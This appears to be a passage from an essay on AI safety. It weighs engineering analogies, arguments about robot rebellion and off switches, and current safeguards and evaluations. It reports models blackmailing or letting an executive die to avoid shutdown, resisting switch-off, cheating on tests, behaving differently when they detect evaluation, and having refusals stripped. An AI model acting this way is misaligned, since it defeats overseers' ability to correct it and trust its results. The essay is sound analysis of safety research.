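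They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because nobody could put thousands of cars that drove badly on the roads to collect data.

They also give the less reassuring example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. This fault came to light only after hospitals had started using the tool, though Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow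 to adopt complex models.

Their essay treats the risks of AI as coming mainly from deployment rather than development. That is true of the sepsis tool, which could not harm a patient until a hospital installed it, but less true of AI agents. An agent that gets out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, can affect other people's computers while its developer is still testing it.

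Slow adoption also does nothing to hold back criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. The two authors acknowledge this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that the transition will not be "smooth by default", and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Their remedy is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. They cite programs that search software for weaknesses far faster than any person can. These have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

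This position is sensible, but it differs from Asimov's because he wanted to put the safeguard inside the robot, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want to strengthen whatever the robot might damage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote to clear up misreadings of their essay, even warns against trying to prevent all harm, because AI's effects are too hard to foresee. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The critic is right that this doesn't follow, but gradual effects do leave more time to learn from mistakes.

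### Downer's objection

John Downer, who studied the torn roof of the Aloha airliner, draws nearly the opposite lesson from aviation. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) asks why airliners almost never crash, when tests and calculations can always miss an error and it therefore ought to be impossible to make a complex machine almost perfectly reliable. He argues that engineers achieved this without foreseeing every danger, by keeping the basic design much the same for decades, flying it for an enormous number of hours, and correcting the mistakes that crashes exposed.

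Other industries can copy aviation's tests and paperwork, but they can't easily copy its experience. Downer therefore thinks the success of airliners should make people more doubtful about reactors, deep-sea drilling platforms and systems of nuclear deterrence. Letting those fail a few hundred times in order to make them safe would do too much harm.

Concorde came from the same industry as ordinary jets and met equally demanding rules. It carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. Its earlier record was weak evidence that it was safe, because the small fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights. That one crash gave it a rate of more than ten fatal accidents per million flights, far worse than that of ordinary jets.

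Downer's argument is strongest against the view that careful engineering is enough by itself. It is weaker as a prediction of disaster, because engineers also learn from faults that harm nobody, such as a cracked reactor pipe found before the core melts. For AI, the important question is whether small failures will teach developers enough to prevent large ones.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

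AI has had plenty of small failures. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected them. Engineers can learn from failures like this without much harm being done, which supports LeCun's analogy. But the steam in a boiler and the number of seats on an aircraft limit how much harm one accident can do. An AI agent has no such physical limit, and thousands of copies of a model can share the same fault. LeCun said in 2023 that existing systems posed no existential risk. Even if he was right, his analogy also requires AI to stay too weak to cause a catastrophe until engineers have learned how to prevent one.

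AI designs are less stable than those of all three machines, because developers replace their leading models so often. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that a hospital or a bank doesn't have to switch each time. It can choose one version, test it thoroughly and keep it for years, as long as the developer keeps supplying it. But nobody can do this with the newest and most capable models, where any unfamiliar dangers would appear first.

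Nobody fully understands how neural networks work, but pessimists sometimes make too much of this, since nobody fully understood boilers in 1865 either. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compared the risks of software with those of early steam power. Boiler makers acquired the science they needed, although people kept dying in the meantime. The physics of steel doesn't change, so what they learned in 1880 was still true in 1910, whereas researchers who work out how one AI model reaches its decisions may have to start again with the next. LeCun's guardrails might make AI systems easier to understand, because engineers could read the constraints directly, but they would still have to understand the model of the world that makes the predictions.

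AI failures should in some ways be easier to investigate than plane crashes. A developer can keep a complete record of what a model did and run it again under the same conditions, while crash investigators can't repeat the flight. But the developer usually owns both the records and the model, and decides what outsiders see. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has a legal right to the evidence and publishes what it finds. The board also investigates some crashes of self-driving cars, so AI best meets this condition when it is part of a machine that already has independent investigators.

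As examples of regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American regulator of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which will impose strict requirements on high-risk uses. But a model that can write poems, book flights and break into computers doesn't fall under any one regulator. Recalling a model is also harder than condemning a boiler, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download and copy. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say these models are only months behind the best closed ones, and they conclude that governments can't rely on keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. Boiler inspectors rarely had to worry about people causing explosions on purpose.

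LeCun's comparison therefore works well for emergency brakes and quite well for medical software, but poorly for the general-purpose systems he was asked about. Downer's objection applies to those systems if they can do catastrophic harm, and less to the rest. Developers could make the comparison fit better by keeping each model in service for longer, giving outsiders the records of its failures and waiting for the results before building a more powerful one. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Aircraft makers face the same pressure, but none can sell an airliner until a regulator has certified it. The boiler industry needed similar rules and got them 50 years after the Sultana explosion.

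## Is a robot rebellion a kind of accident?

None of the machines in the disasters so far had goals. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and the Shuttle's O-rings failed, but neither was acting on an intention. Accident theory grew out of cases like these, so it can show that safeguards fail without showing that robots would rebel. Someone could accept everything Perrow wrote and still agree with Asimov that robot rebellion is unrealistic.

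### Three routes to a rebellion

To rebel, a machine needs an aim that it pursues against its makers' instructions. It might get that aim from resentment, from a malfunction, or from competently pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly. People often confuse these causes. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune magazine feature, lists the sorcerer's apprentice and "Frankenstein's frustrated monster" as examples of a single ancient fear. But the monster hates its maker, whereas the broom that nearly drowns the apprentice is only fetching water, as he told it to.

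Resentment, the motive of Frankenstein's creature, requires something like feelings.

A malfunction can produce a rebellion only if it corrupts the machine's goal and leaves its abilities intact. Most faults instead make a machine worse at everything, as happened with the humanoid robot that flailed at its handlers. But some small faults could corrupt the goal alone. Suppose a program scores possible actions by how much good they do. If a programmer types a minus sign in place of a plus, the program will pick the worst action as skilfully as it would have picked the best.

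A robot rebellion can begin with the same sort of mistake as an accident: a badly specified goal. The makers ask for something slightly different from what they want, and the machine is good at delivering it. It may do damage as a side effect without malfunctioning or being angry. The damage is at first an accident, because not even the machine intends it. The accident becomes a rebellion if people tell the machine to stop and it carries on because stopping would get in the way of the goal.

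Asimov's argument works best against the idea that robots would rebel out of resentment. Engineers don't need to give a mind pride or a grievance (although Susan Calvin thinks his own robots have both). He treats malfunctions like a jammed pressure cooker, as something that safeguards will reduce but not eliminate. In 1964 he says almost nothing about badly specified goals, even though the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" come close to having one. His argument rules out robots that turn on their makers "for no purpose", but a robot with a badly specified goal would have a purpose that its makers gave it.

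### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this danger four years before Asimov stated his argument. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that the press treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would take over.

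*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, argues against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that used past games to adjust how much weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

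Wiener worried about machines that are both fast and literal-minded. A factory that runs on the rule "make as many bottles as possible" may bankrupt its owner, who discovers that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after a factory's machinery kills his son. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

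Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough. A driver with good brakes may still hit a wall before he can react, and the operators of a fast machine may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". The operators at Three Mile Island were in this position with a machine that had no intelligence. Wiener thought the danger was avoidable, and in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he attributed it to "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

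Four months after Wiener's article, Science printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel said that a machine has no will and that, except for occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

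This is a good answer to anyone who expects computers to feel resentment, but it doesn't really answer Wiener. A genie that grants a wish exactly as worded also adds nothing of its own, and the wisher still regrets it. Samuel's mention of subsidiary intentions weakens his case further. If a machine can work out smaller aims from the large one its programmer gave it, some may be aims the programmer never thought of and would not have liked.

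Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". This was a fair verdict on the computers of 1981, which had done a lot of good, but those computers still could not work out many subsidiary aims.

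### Why a chess robot might resist being turned off

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory notices the problem too late, but the factory doesn't resist him. In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a more intelligent machine might resist. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so by its own standard, letting this happen is very bad. A robot intelligent enough to see this will try to prevent the shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

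Omohundro thought the same reasoning applied to nearly every goal. A machine with a goal also has reason to acquire resources, which help with almost anything, and to stop people from changing that goal.

Suppose a robot is fetching coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling its off switch would raise its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent. The gain is small, but a robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee has no reason to forgo it unless disabling the switch would also hinder the delivery.

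Omohundro did not expect ordinary barriers to restrain such machines for long, because an intelligent machine "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), is more encouraging because it states that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Asimov could have replied that counteracting dangers is a normal part of engineering.

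The argument also requires that the machine's model of the world include its off switch. The best chess programs play far better than any human, yet they do nothing to stop people from closing them, because they evaluate only moves on the board. A robot that runs errands in a busy building needs a much broader model of the world, including the people in it.

### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took Omohundro's argument seriously and looked for a design it would not apply to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, presents one in a simple mathematical game.

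A robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a human. It wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure how good or bad the action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Say the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and she knows what she wants, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because her decision whether to use it is useful information.

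The result changes if she makes mistakes. The last column below shows what waiting is worth if she makes the wrong choice one time in 20.

| How sure the robot is that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by waiting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of itself will defer to someone who errs less than once in 100 times and override anyone else. Sometimes it should override people, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will also override an adult.

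If the switch went off at random, like a power cut caused by lightning, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave the switch working.

The model has other limits, most of which its inventors point out. Engineers can't just make the robot extremely unsure, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. The robot can also learn about the human's wishes only through the switch. With another source of information, it might do better by disabling the switch and finding out for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original's assumptions about uncertainty and human error as unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any belief it holds and any pattern of human mistakes. In every version, the robot already wants what is best for the human, but somebody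 has to build that in, which is much of what Wiener was worried about.

Russell turned the idea into a general proposal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

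Like Asimov, Russell wants to build the safeguard into the robot's mind, but his safeguard is doubt rather than a firm command like the First Law. A robot that is certain it knows what counts as harm has grounds to overrule anyone who disagrees. Williamson's humanoids have that certainty, so by the logic of the game they have no reason to leave anyone an off switch.

### Pinker's case against the robot uprising

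The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known modern version of Asimov's argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). *Popular Science* published part of the book as "We're told to fear robots."

He first argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans combine intelligence with a wish to dominate because they evolved by competing with each other. Engineers who design a mind can leave that wish out. He thinks expecting an intelligent machine to enslave us is like expecting jet planes to swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

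Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single substance that a machine could have without limit. He argues that minds have knowledge of particular subjects and gain it by testing ideas in the world, which takes time however fast the processor runs. A machine that wanted to improve itself would need chip factories, power stations and people willing to run them. Without human help it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker grants that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, and he advises against building one.

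Pinker thinks stories about AI disasters caused by badly specified goals are absurd. In one standard example, engineers tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. In another, they tell it to make paper clips, and it turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require humans who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange matter but can't understand a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing one aim against another.

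Without these fantasies, Pinker concludes, AI is like any other technology. Engineers develop it gradually, test it "before it is implemented" and keep adjusting it for safety. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay about Wiener, he adds that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He finds it strange to assume that the same societies will suddenly hand the physical world over to untested machines.

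### The replies

Russell uses the coffee example to answer Pinker in *Human Compatible*. He argues that even if engineers leave out the wish to survive, a machine will acquire it as a step towards whatever goal they give it. This is a strong reply to the claim about motives. It also makes it odd that Pinker cites Russell in support, quoting him as saying that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Russell also co-wrote the off-switch paper, which warns that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than beating a champion program at the board game Go.

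Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, had already replied to an earlier version of Pinker's argument. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) compares a superintelligence to builders who destroy an ant colony to put up houses, though they don't hate ants. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can also wreck a city without feeling anything. Torres is right that harm doesn't require malice, and this answers much of what Pinker says about dominance.

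Torres also suggests that giving a machine 90 per cent of the right values may be no better than dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number. That is less convincing, since people with somewhat different values live together all the time. Torres would probably reply that none of them is powerful enough to ignore the rest.

In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admires the book and considers other threats more urgent than AI, but he notices that Pinker's arguments about AI conflict. If intelligence and goals are as separate as Pinker says, a very intelligent machine could have a goal that looks insane to us. It might understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they specified, just as intelligent people sometimes devote their lives to stupid or evil ends. On whether people would avoid building a dangerous machine, Aaronson points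 out that people built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed excellent at the time, and that computer code is easier to copy than a bomb.

Some of Pinker's case has lasted better than these replies suggest. The AI models of 2026 are good at working out what people mean, and a chatbot told to "kill the light" would understand that it should switch off the lamp. That makes crude misunderstandings like the flooded town less likely, but a model might still understand a request and not do what was asked. His remark that no program had tried to take over the lab was true in 2018, but since then experimenters have found AI models that act against instructions to finish a task.

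Pinker's appeal to testing is weaker. Accident deaths have fallen, but as he says himself, engineers achieved this by learning from machines that had already hurt people. Testing also works best on a machine that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Unlike a bridge, a machine whose goal depends on its being released might behave differently during a test in order to pass.

### Do most goals really lead to power-seeking?

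Several philosophers have instead attacked Omohundro's side of the argument, specifically the thesis of instrumental convergence. This thesis holds that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the thesis in 2014 to argue that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a machine far more intelligent than people.

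In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines an agent choosing among several actions, with desires drawn at random from the set of all possible desires. If there are four actions, the agent has a one in four chance of choosing each, unless rationality itself favours one of them. He asks which kinds of action the agent is more likely to choose than this baseline.

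Gallow finds three biases: the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its present desires, and actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards surviving, acquiring resources or becoming more intelligent. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology first would delay the milk. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction.

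Others go further. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove one of Gallow's three biases. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin doubts that the leading accounts of what it means to promote a goal can support the frightening conclusions. David Thorstad has examined the theorems that are supposed to show that AI agents will tend to seek power, and thinks they show much less.

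These philosophers have a good case against the claim that catastrophe follows from nearly any goal. Their case is weaker against the coffee example, which requires only one machine that has a goal it can't achieve while switched off and knows that someone may switch it off. A machine that is switched off also usually has no later choices, so Gallow's third bias would often favour staying on, and he accepts that this bias and a preference for staying on can overlap.

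Companies also don't pick goals at random. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the objection that a machine trained for a task will probably want to do that task. If so, an obsession with paper clips is less likely, but a machine that wants to do its job still has a reason to keep running until the job is done.

### When the machine keeps trying

If a boiler's safety valve works 999 times in 1,000, it fails the other time by chance, because the boiler does not search for ways around it. Even without ill will, a machine pursuing a goal may try one way after another around a safeguard that blocks it, as a navigation program tries other routes when a road is closed.

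Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of a machine's attempts to do something forbidden, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the machine has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The same calculation applies to a boiler's safety valve that has to work 1,000 times, except that the machine, unlike the boiler, can choose how many attempts to make.

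Catching failed attempts greatly reduces the chance that the machine gets through. The table shows that chance over 1,000 attempts if people catch some of the failures and end the run at the first one they catch.

| Share of failed attempts that people catch | Chance that the machine gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% |

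The safeguard itself is no better in the last row than in the first, but an alarm that goes off half the time makes the machine about 300 times less likely to succeed, because the machine usually gets only one or two tries. This supports Asimov's argument, since engineers can build alarms even where they can't build perfect barriers.

The figures are accurate only if the attempts are independent. A machine that learned from each failure would succeed more often than the table shows, and one that kept repeating the same failed attempt would succeed less often.

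The figures in the table also hold only if ending the run ends the problem. If the owner restarts the same machine unchanged after each run, the chance that it gets through at least once in 500 runs goes back up to 63 per cent. An alarm protects people only if somebody finds out what the machine was trying to do and fixes the cause before using it again, which NASA failed to do with the Shuttle's O-rings.

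## How are safeguards built into today's AI systems and robots, and how well do they work?

Asimov was right that makers would add safeguards. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, screen their inputs and outputs, and limit what they can access. Google DeepMind has named a robot safety test after him. But these safeguards only make harmful behaviour less likely, whereas the First Law made it impossible for a robot's brain to choose it. The difference comes largely from how engineers make the models.

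### Nobody designs the thinking

Asimov's third step was that engineers would have designed a robot's thinking and could therefore put safeguards into it. The engineers who build language models design a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a procedure for adjusting them, but they don't design the thinking. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the procedure changes the numbers slightly to make better predictions more likely. No engineer chooses any particular number. By the end of training, the model can draft a contract or explain a joke, and its makers have to run experiments to find out how it does so.

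This removes one step from Asimov's argument, but it doesn't show that safeguards are impossible. A dog trainer can teach a dog not to bite without understanding its brain, but can't inspect the brain to confirm that the dog will never bite anyone.

Training can also change more than engineers intend. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe how another team took language models that had already had safety training and trained them further on one narrow task, writing insecure computer code. The models then began to misbehave on unrelated subjects too.

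### Ratings and written principles

After the first stage of training, a model is erratic and often ignores instructions, so companies train it further using people's ratings of its answers. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second would rate highly. If the raters consistently prefer harmless answers, the model gives them more often. But the method is limited by the raters' judgement. Someone who can't tell whether a long proof is correct may reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

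Companies also use written principles, which are the closest thing in AI to the Three Laws. Anthropic described this method in 2022 and called the list of principles a constitution. One AI model rates another's answers against the constitution, and developers use the ratings to train the second model. This is cheaper than hiring people to rate everything. But both models may have started as copies of the same network, and if so, they may miss the same problems.

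Both methods adjust the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned, rather than giving it a rule that it must check before it acts.

### Safeguards outside the model

Filters are separate programs, often AI models, that scan a user's request or the main model's answer and block dangerous content. Companies often build a filter for one subject, such as biological weapons, so it does little about others.

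Sandboxes and permissions limit what an AI agent can do, whatever it has learned. An agent that has no access to a company's bank account can't easily empty it. These limits are much like the fence around an industrial robot, and they have the same drawback, because people regularly need to loosen them to get useful work done.

Robots can have all of these safeguards and physical ones as well. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of a set of models that control robots, describes several layers, from a model that reasons about whether an action is safe before taking it down to simpler systems that take over when needed, for instance to avoid a collision. Google says in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a later model successfully stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. In a factory, a row of light beams does the same job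 without having to recognise a person.

A robot can also have limits on its speed and force, and a stop button that cuts the power. The button works even if the model is wrong about everything, as long as someone can reach it in time. It is less safe on a two-legged robot, which may fall on someone when the power goes off.

People can also remove safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that simple techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals of models that developers publish for anyone to download. Whoever runs such a model can also switch off its filters. The model still works afterward, much as Nestor 10 did with half of the First Law missing.

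### Asimov's Laws as instructions

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's Laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Today anyone can paste the Laws into a model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), comparing the Three Laws with hundreds of other constitutions.

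Their test, the ASIMOV benchmark, consists of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. To write some of them, the researchers took pictures of ordinary homes and offices, used an image generator to add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw, and had a model suggest good and bad instructions for the scene. They based other questions on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped the corridor and is about to leave without putting out warning signs. A model's score is the share of its answers that match people's judgements of the instructions. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

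The researchers also ran the test with a model they had told to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. This shows how much of the good judgement comes from the rules and how much must come from the model. The table gives some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules given to the model | Normal model | Model told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
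| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 rules inspired by science fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, then amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The Three Laws improved the normal model's score only slightly, and even that gain is doubtful because the model was asked a vaguer question when it had no constitution. On the hospital questions alone, the Laws lowered Gemini's score by about two points and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by about one and a half.

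They helped the reversed model much more, but still less than the longer lists did. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules leave less to interpretation. A model with bad values can reinterpret the word "harm" much more easily than a rule against leaving a fenced area. The disadvantage is length. The constitution in the last row has almost 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel, so few people would read all of it.

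Sermanet and colleagues also tried to repair the Laws automatically. A model looked for a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, then wrote an amendment. For example, the First Law seems to forbid surgery, so the model added that a robot should minimise harm overall. After ten rounds, the Three Laws' average score over the two versions of the test had fallen from 75 per cent to 68. Clarke had warned that additions to the Laws would create new problems, but the same process considerably improved some of the generated constitutions.

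The science fiction rules did surprisingly well for their length. One is that the robot "shall not assume my analysis is infallible", which is close to the doubt Stuart Russell wants to build into machines. The sources for a companion project, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), include *The Rest of the Robots*, where Asimov made his argument.

In live trials over a video link, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because its rules required it to protect fragile items, and to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a model needs common sense to apply one.

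### Knowing that something is dangerous

A high score on these questions shows that a model usually agrees with people about what is dangerous, but not that a robot would act safely. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using a second version of the benchmark that adds video and physical limits.

When a scene was described in words, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic picked the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, where the best score was 74 per cent. Two of the three were also much worse at recognising risks in video, which matters because a robot has to work from its camera footage.

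The models did worst when they had to keep a robot's own limits in mind. For example, the researchers told a model that its robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms and asked it to point to the objects in a picture that it could lift. Depending on the model, it pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The researchers chose difficult pictures, so robots in ordinary kitchens would presumably do better, but a factory would not accept a light beam that missed a third of the people who walked through it.

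To obey the First Law's clause about inaction, a robot must act in time. Jindal and colleagues showed AI models short videos of accidents and asked them for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. The models fast enough to run on a robot are the smaller ones, which generally did worse on the safety tests.

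Jindal and colleagues then trained a robot model on just 200 examples of obeying physical limits, and it broke fewer rules than any of the other models. The examples were made the same way as the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result supports Asimov's view that engineers can improve safeguards when they try. Google DeepMind already trains its robot-reasoning models on questions from the original benchmark, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

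### What models did when a company planned to replace them

None of these tests gives the model a reason to choose the dangerous answer. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several companies such a reason. Each model acted as an email assistant at an invented firm, with a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails it read revealed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

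Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. They apparently understood what people want, as Pinker expected an intelligent machine to, but still made the threat.

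Anthropic also tried adding explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage. In one comparison, this reduced blackmail from 96 per cent of runs to 37 per cent. Plain-English instructions therefore helped a good deal, but they didn't reliably prevent harm as Asimov's First Law is meant to. In a more extreme version of the test, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the call for help. Most of the models would cancel it.

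Critics object that the set-up was artificial. The emails contained little besides the threat and the affair, and it left the model few other ways to save itself. A model trained on novels may simply have continued the story in the obvious way. Anthropic conceded much of this and said that it knew of no such blackmail in real use. The objection is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast. It is less reassuring about the cause, because an agent that is only following a plot can still blackmail someone.

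Anthropic's newer models do much better. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had completed the test without resorting to blackmail. Training on examples of resisting temptation helped only a little, but examples that also explained why to resist helped much more. Anthropic suspects that the models learned the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. If so, the plots that Asimov was tired of may have made real AI models behave slightly worse. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs did help.

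A perfect score on a famous test is limited evidence, because developers know what the test contains. Other results from 2026 are worse. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking skills. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan of how often models exploit a loophole instead of doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Cheating on a task is much milder than blackmail, but these models also did something their users had not asked for.

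### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. People had programmed the cars to do that, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

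Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever made some runs seem real may itself have made blackmail more likely.

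In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Part of this drop may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. After the training, they remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they weakened it.

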